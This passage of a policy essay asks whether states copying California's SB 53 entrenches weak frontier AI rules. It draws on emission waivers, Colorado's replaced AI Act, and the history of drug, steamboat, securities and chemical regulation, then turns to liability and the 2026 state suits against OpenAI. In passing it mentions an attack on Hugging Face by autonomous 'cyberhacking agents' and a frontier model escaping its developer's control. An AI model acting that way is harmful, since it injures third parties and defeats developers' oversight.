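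The arrangement depends on the EPA's waivers, which the federal government has attacked since 2025. In February 2025 the EPA reclassified three waivers as "rules" and sent them to Congress. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel recent federal rules by a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Bars EPA Effort to Send California Vehicle Emissions Rules to Congress* (2026). Congress cancelled all three waivers, which covered electric cars, electric trucks and nitrogen oxide pollution from heavy engines. President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June 2025, and California and ten other states sued the same day, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The states argued that a waiver is a decision on one state's request, not a rule. If the cancellations stand, the act also stops the EPA from approving substantially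 the same thing again without new legislation.

A year later the EPA tried the same method on older waivers. It reclassified four in June 2026, dating from 2009 to 2024, and two more in July, according to the U.S. District Court's opinion in *California v. U.S. Env't Prot. Agency* (2026). The first four covered greenhouse gas and smog-forming emissions from cars, and small engines like those in garden equipment. Sierra Club's *Federal Judge Blocks Trump EPA's Efforts to Attack Clean Air Waivers* (2026) notes that carmakers had complied with one of the greenhouse gas standards since 2009. In September, Judge Beryl Howell issued a preliminary injunction ordering the EPA to restore the four waivers' earlier status while the case continues. The EPA said it was considering an appeal, according to Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards*.

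California's emission rules lasted through decades of industry opposition and several changes of government, so copying can entrench a strict rule as well as a weak one. But every state that copied them depended on the same legal permission, which made them all vulnerable at once. By contrast, each state enacts its own frontier AI law, so a court ruling against California's would not automatically cancel Illinois's.

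### Colorado's AI Act and Virginia's veto

Colorado began with a much stricter AI law than California's. Its AI Act of May 2024 covered "high-risk" systems, which help make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or medical care. Developers of these systems and businesses using them had to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The businesses also had to run risk-management programs and assess the systems' effects. The act required reports to the state attorney general but did not let individuals sue.

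Other states introduced bills similar to Colorado's act, but only Virginia's reached the governor in much the same form. Levi and Ridgway (2025), in *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions*, say that it "generally mirrored" Colorado's act, but law firms saw it as friendlier to business, according to Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting "algorithmic discrimination"* (2025). Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025, writing that its "rigid framework" did not account for a fast-moving industry and would be especially hard on small companies. The House sustained the veto on 2 April, according to Plural Policy (2025).

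Some consumer groups also opposed the Virginia bill. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) argued that loopholes would have made it almost meaningless. Virginia's drafters had softened Colorado's design, which lost them the support of advocates without winning over industry. Texas legislators narrowed their proposal much further, dropping most of the duties in a Colorado-style draft. The law they passed in 2025 prohibits companies from building AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully.

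Colorado's act never took effect. Legislators failed to amend it in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that August, and only postponed its start from February to June 2026. On 9 April 2026, xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued, arguing that the act violated free speech, equal protection and other constitutional rights. The federal government joined xAI's side on 24 April. Three days later a magistrate judge paused enforcement with Colorado's agreement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

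Legislators then moved quickly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that senators introduced the replacement on 1 May. The Senate approved the final text 34 to 1, the House had voted 57 to 6, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) sets out the difference between the two laws:

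| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Risk programs and impact assessments | Required | Not required |
| Notices to people affected | Yes | Yes, with an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | On request, where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General, usually after 60 days' warning until 2030 |
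| Start date | June 2026 after a delay | 1 January 2027 |

Observers disagree about how much Colorado gave up. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) says that the new law focuses on what systems do to people instead of on the technology. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists what was lost, starting with the duty of care. The new law dropped the duties meant to prevent discrimination. It now mostly requires disclosure, though people can also have wrong data corrected and ask a human to reconsider a decision. In CBS News's *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the new act, says that the old one was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been a little ahead of his time.

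Even the narrower replacement law faces resistance. The court's pause also covers it, and xAI can file a new motion within 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups pressed him in October to give companies more time to comply.

Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 14 laws on companion chatbots and similar programs enacted in the first half of the year, so Colorado's retreat does not show that states reject strict AI rules in general. Most of these laws built on those California and New York passed in 2025, and more came from states under full Republican control than from those under full Democratic control. Colorado also passed a chatbot law in the same session that replaced its AI Act. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protections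 against algorithmic discrimination, however. Legislators seem more willing to copy rules aimed at a specific harm that voters recognize than broad ones.

Colorado's act was also broad. It covered employers, lenders, insurers and hospitals across the state, which gave it thousands of potential opponents. A liability law limited to frontier developers would apply to a handful of companies. They are rich and would fight hard, but they would have fewer local businesses to recruit as allies.

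### The four cases compared

| First law | First design | States with similar laws | Direction of later change | Stronger design adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California breach law, 2002 | Disclosure after a breach | All | Mostly stronger, with exemptions for low-risk breaches | Yes: security duties in several states and fixed damages in California |
| Virginia privacy law, 2021, from Washington's bill | Consumer rights enforced by the attorney general | Nearly half have a privacy law, mostly on this model | Stronger since 2024 | Partly: Maryland limits collection, but no general right to sue by June 2026 |
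| California car standards, from the 1960s | Binding limits above the federal level | About a third at some point | Stronger until Congress cancelled three waivers in 2025 | Strict from the start |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | Duty of care, assessments and disclosure | None in force | Weaker, before it took effect | No: legislators replaced it with a narrower law |

Breach notification laws are the closest match for SB 53's design, and they give the most encouragement to people who see disclosure as a first step. But breaches are common and victims get letters about them, so each breach reminded voters and legislators that the law might need work. The theft of a frontier model might never become public, so frontier AI laws may lack the pressure that improved breach laws.

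The privacy laws give more support to the entrenchment view, particularly on lawsuits. Industry groups told legislators in state after state that departing from the common text was a drawback in itself, and one governor used a version of that argument to justify a veto. But the same companies also opposed lawsuits where there was no common text, so the privacy laws don't show how many states would have allowed lawsuits if Virginia had never passed its law.

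Timing also limits the comparison. California added security duties two years after its breach law and fixed-sum damages sixteen years after it. Maryland's limits on data collection came three years after Virginia's law. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so the lack of a frontier liability law today is weak evidence that copying has prevented one. If the breach laws are a guide, California may be the first state to go beyond SB 53, as it was with its own breach law.

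Four cases are too few to estimate how often copied laws become hard to change, and only the Colorado case tested a strict AI law against the industry's current political strength. All four also involve harms that happen often enough to count, unlike the disasters that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent.

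## How disclosure and approval rules changed for drugs, steamboats, securities and chemicals

Laws on older dangers have had longer to change than the privacy and data breach laws that states copied. Congress first passed weak laws on drugs, steamboats and toxic chemicals, and later required companies to get some kind of official clearance. The change took 32 years for drugs, 14 for steamboats and 40 for chemicals. Securities law changed in the opposite direction, with states first requiring approval and Congress later choosing disclosure.

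### Drugs

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned the interstate sale of drugs whose labels misstated their ingredients or purity. Sellers did not have to show that a drug was safe or effective. Harvey Wiley, the government chemist who had campaigned for the law, thought exposing violations would be enough to stop them. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (Junod, 2018) describes his plan, in which chemists would test products, officials would explain the violations to the makers, and the makers would correct them.

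In 1911 the Supreme Court decided that the 1906 act did not cover false claims about what a drug could cure. Congress outlawed those claims the next year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to deceive. By 1933 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which grew out of Wiley's bureau, had learned the law's weaknesses from years of enforcing it and wanted a new one. The FDA's *Part II*, an official history, describes the agency's exhibit of products that the act allowed. They included a worthless diabetes cure, an eyelash dye that blinded at least one woman, and a radium tonic that slowly killed the people who drank it.

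Senator Royal Copeland introduced a replacement bill in 1933, and Congress took five years and a day to finish work on it. According to Cavers's *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. The bill's few champions spent those years trying to keep Congress from passing one without the provisions they thought essential. They accepted delay rather than a weak law, as the entrenchment view recommends.

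In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company tested the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments, according to the FDA. *Elixir Sulfanilamide* killed 105 people, many of them children, according to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*. It was legal to sell a poisonous drug without testing its safety, so the FDA could seize the product only because its label was false, as "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol.

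President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. Reformers had for years wanted to address most of its subjects, such as cosmetics, factory inspections and false cures. Its most important drug provision was a response to the deaths and required manufacturers to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA credits the public outcry with reshaping this part of the bill and getting the whole bill passed. The drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so the act fell a little short of full licensing.

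Full licensing came in 1962, and this time the reformers had more of their bill ready. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought patients paid too much. His bill would have lowered prices and required proof that drugs worked, but it lacked support in the Senate. Meanwhile, the William S. Merrell Company had applied to sell thalidomide in the United States as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept refusing the application because there was too little evidence that the drug was safe. Doctors then discovered that thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Kefauver alerted reporters to the case in July 1962, and Congress passed a much-revised bill in October. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, notes that the final bill left out most of the provisions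 on price competition.

Only part of the new law addressed the disaster. It tightened the rules on experimental drugs, which companies had been free to send to any qualified researcher if they labelled them as experimental. But its best-known requirement, proof of effectiveness, had little to do with thalidomide, whose problem was safety. Kelsey had already kept the drug off the market under the 1938 act. Kefauver had drafted the effectiveness requirement for other reasons, and the disaster got it passed. If a serious AI accident leads to a hurried law, its content may likewise depend on which bills have already been drafted.

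Approval rules can also preserve mistakes. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argues that the laws of 1938 and 1962 made animal testing the standard for drug safety, and calls them products of "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice. The argument is one-sided, since the drug does cause them in rabbits, but Congress kept the requirement for animal tests until 2022.

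Drug companies and regulators both accept trials that compare patients who take a drug with patients who don't. No comparable trial exists for a frontier model, so a licensing law written after an AI accident might lock in a poor test. Drugs are also easier to recall. FDA agents recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons of *Elixir Sulfanilamide*, but nobody can recall a model once thieves have copied its weights.

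### Steamboats

States regulated steamboats before Congress did. Alabama required inspections in 1826, and over the next decade Louisiana, Indiana, Kentucky, Illinois and Wisconsin passed similar laws, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The laws had almost no effect, because each applied only to travel inside its own state and most boats crossed state lines.

In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The Senate had already passed a safety bill that year, and the disaster moved the House to act, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). The act of July 1838, the first federal safety regulation, relied mainly on liability. In a lawsuit, an explosion counted as evidence of the owner's negligence unless the owner rebutted it, and crew members whose carelessness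 killed someone could face manslaughter charges.

The act also required inspections. A boat's owner asked a federal judge to appoint an inspector, who had to swear to be impartial, but the owner paid the inspector's fee of five dollars for the hull and five for the boiler. *Administration and “The Democracy”* (Mashaw, 2008) explains that this system failed because the act did not define a safe boiler, judges knew little about steamboats, and a captain who travelled long distances could pick the most lenient inspector on the route. The act may also have caused explosions by requiring crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped. On many boats the pumps that refilled the boiler stopped too, so the water ran low and the metal overheated.

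Liability did not make up for these gaps. Prosecutors brought only 18 cases in the act's first ten years and won nine. Six of the nine people convicted had their penalties fully or partly cancelled. Victims seldom sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

Congress replaced this system in August 1852, about a month after the steamer *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson River and killed at least 70 people. The new act had 43 sections, up from 13. Inspectors now received salaries, tested every passenger boat's boiler each year at one and a half times its working pressure, and licensed engineers and pilots. Nine supervising inspectors could write further rules. A Senate committee had already recommended many of the technical provisions in 1840. As a concession to owners, Congress dropped the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. Short's *Steamboat-Inspection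 Service* (1922) still described the 1852 act as the foundation of much of the federal inspection system.

Langlois and his co-writers assembled yearly accident rates for the western rivers. Averaging their yearly figures gives this picture:

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths from explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825 to 1838 | 34 | 286 |
| 1839 to 1852 | 9 | 88 |
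| 1853 to 1860 | 2 | 28 |

Explosions fell by about three-quarters after each of the 1838 and 1852 steamboat acts, but boats were already getting safer as builders improved boilers and crews learned to run them. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, only the 1852 act had a measurable effect. In 1853 boats had less than a quarter of the explosions per mile that the earlier trend predicted. By 1860 they had a little under three-fifths, because the predicted rate had kept falling. Better pumps and gauges were spreading at about the same time, so the law may not account for all of the improvement.

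The figures people saw at the time were cruder. An official report counted 1,571 deaths on the western rivers in the five years before the act and 315 in the five years after. Mashaw warns that the earlier number came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Even if that number is halved, deaths were about two and a half times as high before the act as after. A correspondent who had worked for the law claimed in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that not one passenger had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries since the law took effect.

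The 1852 act proved hard to amend. Its inspectors asked Congress year after year to cover ferries, tugs and freight boats, which were still under the 1838 rules, but Congress had not done so by 1860. In 1864, Congress extended the act to ferries and tugs carrying passengers. Collisions also remained deadly, causing 308 of the 487 deaths on steamers that Scientific American counted in 1860.

Congress first tried to make steamboats safer through liability, found that it did not work for small and poor owners, and partly gave it up to get licensing. This suggests that licensing is not simply the next step up from liability. Frontier developers are much richer than those owners, so the threat of lawsuits should affect them more. Their technology is also newer. The western steamboat engine had reached its final form by about 1840, so legislators in 1852 could specify plate thickness and maximum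 pressure without much fear that the rules would soon be out of date. That stability made a fourteen-year delay tolerable. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is only nine years old.

### Securities

In 1911 Kansas passed a law against swindlers who sold worthless shares. To sell securities there, a company had to give the state bank commissioner its accounts and business plan. The commissioner could forbid the sale if the plan seemed unfair or the company did not promise a fair return. Other states copied the idea quickly, and by 1933 every state except Nevada had some law on selling securities. Some of these "blue sky laws", named after promoters who would sell a piece of the sky, only punished fraud, but many let officials judge an offering's merits. The Supreme Court upheld this kind of law in 1917.

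A strict design can therefore spread by copying as easily as a modest one. But this strict design had the same weakness as the early steamboat laws. A firm could avoid it by selling securities by mail from another state, and an association of investment bankers was telling its members this as early as 1915.

In response to the stock market crash of 1929, Congress required disclosure instead of adopting the Kansas approach. An early draft of the federal bill would have let officials stop offerings by unsound companies. Roosevelt did not want the government to seem to guarantee an investment, and a new group of drafters started over, borrowing from British company law. The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to disclose its finances and risks before selling shares to the public. Officials can stop an offering because its disclosures are false or incomplete, but not because it is a bad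 investment. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 extended disclosure to companies whose shares already trade and created the Securities and Exchange Commission to enforce both acts.

The 1933 act also let investors sue over important falsehoods in a company's registration statement. Buyers can recover their losses from the company even if it was careful, and from its directors and bankers unless they can show they checked properly. Congress adopted disclosure and liability together, which none of the three frontier AI laws did, so the success of securities disclosure is weak evidence that disclosure works on its own.

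Federal disclosure rules and state approval rules for securities existed side by side for 63 years. In 1980 Massachusetts stopped its residents from buying shares in Apple's first public offering because officials thought them too risky. In 1996 Congress took away the states' power to review securities listed on the main national exchanges, along with mutual funds and some private sales, though states can still prosecute fraud. The change came after years of complaints from securities firms about satisfying dozens of regulators, not after a disaster. Congress agreed that much of the work was duplicated.

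Congress has strengthened federal disclosure several times since 1933. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, a 2002 act set up an independent board to inspect auditors. But Congress has not let federal officials reject ordinary share offerings on their merits, even after the 2008 financial crisis. Supporters of the entrenchment view could point out that this disclosure design has lasted 93 years. Defenders of disclosure would answer that it has lasted because it suits securities. Investors can read the documents and decline to buy, and a court can make up a loss with money. An AI model that helps someone engineer a virus is different, because the people the virus kills had no chance to decline the model.

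### Toxic chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 looked stronger than a disclosure law because it let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order tests and restrict or ban chemicals. A company had to notify the agency 90 days before making a new chemical, but it did not have to run any particular tests first, and most notices included no data on health effects. If the agency did nothing in those 90 days, production could begin. The act also allowed about 62,000 chemicals already in use to stay on the market.

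The law made it hard for the EPA to test or restrict existing chemicals. To order tests on one, the agency generally needed evidence that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, and without tests it often had little evidence. By 2005 it had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 existing chemicals. To restrict a chemical, it had to choose the "least burdensome" way of dealing with the risk. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not properly considered milder options. The EPA did not complete another such restriction on an existing chemical for the next 25 years.

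No single disaster exposed these faults. Chemicals usually cause harm slowly, and cancer patients can rarely prove which one was responsible. Even after a gas leak at a plant run by an American company's subsidiary in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress did not rewrite the act. It instead passed a separate disclosure law in 1986 that made companies report the dangerous chemicals they store and release.

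Senator Frank Lautenberg introduced the first of several reform bills in 2005. Pressure from other governments eventually moved the industry toward reform. The European Union adopted a law in 2006 that made companies responsible for providing safety data, and American states began restricting chemicals one by one, especially in children's products. Manufacturers faced different rules in different places, and their customers did not trust the EPA to protect them. Lautenberg and Republican Senator David Vitter agreed on a compromise in 2013. The House passed the final bill by 403 to 12, and President Obama signed it on 22 June 2016.

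Under the reformed act, the EPA must reach a finding on the safety of each new chemical before a company can make it. The agency can order tests more easily and no longer has to choose the least burdensome restriction. In 2024 it used its new powers to ban chrysotile asbestos, the last kind still in use in the country. In exchange, the industry got limits on state regulation. Once the EPA has judged a chemical safe or restricted it, states generally cannot add their own restrictions on the same risks, and they often cannot adopt new ones while the agency is evaluating it. Restrictions that states adopted before late April 2016 survived.

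The old law had produced little data to inform its reform. Its failure over asbestos was more useful to reformers, who could point to a dangerous substance that the EPA had been unable to ban.

The chemical case gives an unexpected reason to worry about copying the first frontier AI law. Because states disagreed, chemical companies accepted a stronger federal law in exchange for a single rule. Three nearly identical AI laws put less pressure on developers to make the same trade. The effect may be modest, because states have passed very different laws on other AI subjects, such as chatbots, and developers would still like one national rule for all of them.

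Chemicals are a better guide than drugs to irreversible harm. The 1976 act itself phased out PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, yet they remain in rivers and fish. But a chemical stays the same while officials study it, whereas developers replace frontier models within months, so a review lasting years would end when few people still used the model.

### Did disasters cause the reforms?

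Historians and political scientists often say that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 drug law, calls this claim commonplace. The cases above fit it only partly.

| Change | Years | Immediate cause | Was the text ready? | What industry obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug labels to proof of safety | 32 | *Elixir Sulfanilamide* | Mostly, but not the proof of safety | Oversight of drug advertising went to another agency |
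| Proof of safety to full approval of drugs | 24 | Thalidomide | Mostly | Most price provisions dropped |
| Steamboat liability to licensing | 14 | A run of accidents | Much of it, for 12 years | End of the presumption of negligence |
| State approval of securities to federal disclosure | 22 | The 1929 crash | No | No federal judgment of an investment's merits |
| Loss of most state approval of securities | 85 | Complaints about cost | No disaster involved | Fewer regulators to satisfy |
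| Weak chemical controls to safety findings | 40 | State and European rules | In earlier bills | Limits on state restrictions |

The three changes that gave officials the most power over new products or operators all came within about a year of well-known deaths. This shows that reforms tend to follow disasters, but not how often disasters lead to reform. Someone deciding whether to rely on a future disaster to fix a weak AI law needs to know how often, and histories of reform are a poor source because they usually leave out disasters that changed nothing.

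Steamboats allow a rough check, because writers on them also recorded accidents that Congress ignored.

| Disaster | Deaths | Federal safety law within a year? |
|---|---|---|
| *Aetna*, 1824 | 13 | No; a bill died in the House |
| *Helen McGregor*, 1830 | About 60 | No; money for research, and a bill that failed in 1832 |
| *Moselle*, 1838 | 151 | Yes |
| *Lucy Walker*, 1844 | Dozens | No |
| *Louisiana*, 1849 | Over 100 | No |
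| *Henry Clay*, 1852 | At least 70 | Yes |
| *Sultana*, 1865 | Over 1,000 | No; Congress reorganized the inspection service in 1871 |

Two of the seven accidents led to a law within a year, but the deadliest did not. After the *Louisiana* exploded, investigators listed sensible reforms but advised against adopting them because they feared federal oppression. The share of all accidents that led to a law within a year is probably lower than two in seven, since these seven are the ones people remembered.

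Britain offers a cleaner comparison, because the same machine, the steam boiler, killed people in different settings. Parliament passed safety laws for railways in 1840 and for passenger steamships in 1851 and 1854. Boilers on land also killed many people in those decades and prompted official inquiries and frequent demands for action, but *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* finds that no system of regular government inspection followed. In Scientific American's *Steam Boilers in Cities*, an American editor complained that the authorities in his own city had done nothing in the two years since a terrible explosion, and that hundreds of similar boilers stood in its cellars. Factory boilers mostly killed workers, while ships and trains carried passengers of every class, which may explain the difference.

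Thalidomide shows that the worst-hit country is not always the first to reform. Most of the affected children were born in West Germany, which did not require companies to prove a drug both safe and effective for official approval until a 1976 law. The United States, where Kelsey had kept the drug off the market, reformed its rules in 1962. It had an agency experienced in reviewing drugs and a senator with a bill.

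The 1938 act covered drugs, medical devices and cosmetics but required proof of safety before sale only for drugs. It set no licensing rule for eyelash dyes, even though the eyelash dye in the FDA's exhibit had helped to pass it. Congress extended approval to the riskiest devices in 1976, after a contraceptive device had injured thousands of women. Most cosmetics still do not need approval, 88 years after the act.

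So disasters seem mainly to speed up reform, and they do so when a draft is available, an agency or legislator is already pushing it, and people can see what caused the harm. Frontier AI has the drafts, including SB 1047 and the model liability bill, but its agencies are weaker. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports but does not review models, so it has no one in Kelsey's position, though New York's new office could build some of the same expertise. Causes may be hard to establish if a company does not have to report a theft or an escape that injured nobody.

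Early signs suggest that AI rules may be strengthened faster than the earlier rules were. The attack on Hugging Face killed no one, yet within about two months OpenAI had asked California for stronger rules and Newsom had ordered work on them. Legislators may act before anyone dies if a near miss is public and its cause is clear.

The drug and steamboat reformers could also learn from accidents because each one killed a limited number of people, and the danger ended when the boat sank or the bottles were recovered. A frontier model that has escaped its developer's control, or whose weights have spread, could go on causing harm while a legislature debated. Even 14 years, the shortest interval among the four cases, would be far too long to wait.

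## Whether liability and licensing remain possible

People hurt in a frontier AI accident could sue without a new statute, because courts already make companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness or defective products. The three frontier AI laws leave those claims in place but mostly do not let anyone sue over violations of the laws themselves.

### The clauses on private lawsuits

A legislature that passes a safety statute can choose not to mention private lawsuits. It can also state that the statute gives nobody a right to sue over violations, which leaves other claims intact. Or it can grant immunity, which removes claims people would otherwise have had.

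California left out liability and licensing. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the act, only the Attorney General can recover the fines, and the only other suits over violations that the act mentions are those by whistleblowers. The Illinois General Assembly went further, writing that nothing in its act may be "construed to establish a private right of action", and New York's text is similar. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, notes that California's act has no comparable clause.

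None of the three laws grants immunity. All of them provide that their duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

| Treatment of private lawsuits | Example | Suit over a violation of the act | Ordinary negligence or product liability claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | California's SB 53 | Unclear, except for whistleblowers | Preserved |
| Expressly not created | New York's and Illinois's acts | No | Preserved |
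| Immunity | Illinois's SB 3444, a bill | No | Barred for the largest disasters |

Legal Examiner correctly states that individuals have no right to sue over harm caused by AI "under SB 315". They can still sue under other laws.

California's omission might matter because the state's unfair competition law lets people who have lost money sue over any unlawful business practice. California courts have allowed such suits even when the statute violated creates no right to sue. A customer who paid for a model could try this if the developer broke its safety framework, though a court might reject the suit because SB 53 lets only the Attorney General seek fines. Even a successful customer could win only a court order and a refund, so the unfair competition law would do little for a non-customer injured with the model's help.

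Existing claims can be hard to win even if a law preserves them. In a negligence suit, the victim must show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the injury. Product liability can make even a careful company pay for injuries caused by its defective product, but courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. If a terrorist uses a model to make a virus that kills people, the developer will argue that the terrorist caused the deaths. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly allows this argument, though a developer could make it in any state.

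The statutes do block stricter local rules. California bars cities and counties from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models for the state.

### A published framework in court

Suppose the company with $2 billion in revenue, whose model can help someone make a dangerous virus, promised a month of biological tests in its safety framework but skipped them. A user then makes the virus, and the victims' families sue for negligence.

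They could first use the framework to show that the company foresaw the danger, since a developer can hardly call a misuse unforeseeable when its own document describes it. They could then compare the framework with those of other developers. Courts treat common practice in an industry as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tug companies did not supply them. A court could likewise expect more of AI developers than any of their frameworks promise.

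The skipped tests would be the families' best evidence. Many courts let jurors hear that a company broke its own rules, but do not treat those rules as the legal standard, because that would punish companies for setting themselves high standards. The frontier AI laws strengthen the families' position by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. In New York, breaking a state statute that imposes a specific duty can be negligence in itself. In California, it can create a presumption of negligence that the company may rebut, and in Illinois it is evidence of negligence that a jury can weigh. The same copied sentence could have a different effect in each state. The developer would reply that a law that lets companies write their own promises sets no standard of care.

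The families would also have to prove that the tests would have exposed the weakness and that the company would have fixed it. The laws help by requiring developers to keep records. A developer may redact what it publishes but must keep the unredacted information for five years, and a court could order the company to produce it. Under the Illinois act, developers must also keep the full audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, as Wilson Sonsini explains.

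A customer or an attorney general could instead sue the developer for deception, arguing that it broke the promises in its framework. Many state consumer protection laws have no good-faith exception like the one in the frontier AI laws. But the virus's victims would gain little from a deception claim, because most would never have read the framework.

A developer that ran every promised test could defend itself with the framework, its test reports and, in Illinois from 2028, a favourable audit. Courts generally treat compliance with a statute as evidence of care, but not as conclusive evidence. Compliance with these laws should count for less than usual, because the developer chose what it had to comply with. The California and New York legislatures also found that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". That finding creates no duty, but it weakens the argument that legislators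 meant publication to be enough.

### The 2026 suits against OpenAI

Nine states sued OpenAI in 2026 under laws that apply to companies in general. Florida was the first, on 1 June, and also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* sorts Florida's claims into consumer protection, product liability and tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state is asking the court to find that OpenAI breached a duty of care to Florida's consumers and that its marketing of ChatGPT is a public nuisance. The Attorney General is also seeking damages on behalf of the state's residents.

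After the attack on Hugging Face became public, attorneys general from 15 states wrote to Altman on 3 August that OpenAI had released an experimental model without reasonable controls (State attorneys general, 2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The complaints also cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa brings a separate claim over how the company tested autonomous agents. OpenAI said that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

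Among other allegations, the states accuse OpenAI of breaking a voluntary pledge to give a larger share of its computing power to safety research. This closely resembles a claim that a developer broke its own safety framework. Where a frontier AI law applies, large developers must publish their safety practices, so an attorney general has more statements to compare with the company's conduct.

The nine states were able to sue without having frontier AI laws. The eight October complaints also share lawyers and long identical passages, which shows that copying can spread liability as well as transparency.

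The sums at stake could be far larger than the fines in the frontier AI laws. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the October suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. That settlement is 6,000 times the highest fine for one violation in New York or Illinois, although it covered many claims.

In mid-October the states' claims against OpenAI were still waiting to be heard in nine state courts. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* calls it an open question whether Florida's theories will survive, because product liability law developed around physical goods. One earlier ruling favours the states. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a boy who killed himself after long conversations with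 a chatbot. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The companies later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

Suits like these test liability for injuries to individuals. The damages from a disaster that killed thousands could exceed what a developer is worth, and a lawsuit could not recover the difference. This is the best argument for requiring insurance or licensing in addition to liability.

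### Bills to extend or limit liability

Legislators have proposed both new liability for AI developers and protection from it:

| Bill | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island S 358, 2025 | Developers pay for some harm to bystanders even if they were careful | Did not pass in 2025 |
| California AB 316, 2025 | Defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously | Enacted |
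| California SB 243, 2025 | Users injured by violations of a chatbot safety law may sue | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 3261, 2026 | Developers are liable for serious harm to children | Left out of SB 315 |
| Federal RISE Act, 2025 | Immunity for errors when professionals use AI, if developers publish technical details | Not law by its proposed start date of 1 December 2025 |
| California SB 813, first version, 2025 | A defence in injury suits for developers certified by a private body | Did not pass in 2025 |
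| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | Immunity for mass-casualty harm if developers publish safety reports | Left out of SB 315 after OpenAI withdrew its support |

California enacted its two liability measures on 13 October 2025, two weeks after SB 53. Neither targets frontier developers specifically, but AB 316 applies to them and removes an argument they might have used in court. A state that has just passed a transparency law can therefore still extend liability. The broader Rhode Island bill did not pass, although the state had no frontier AI law that opponents could have called sufficient.

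Developers have a clear reason to want immunity in return for publication, since the largest ones already publish safety frameworks. SB 3444 would have required little beyond what those developers already did, and it would have protected them from the largest claims they could face unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

### Why immunity tends to last

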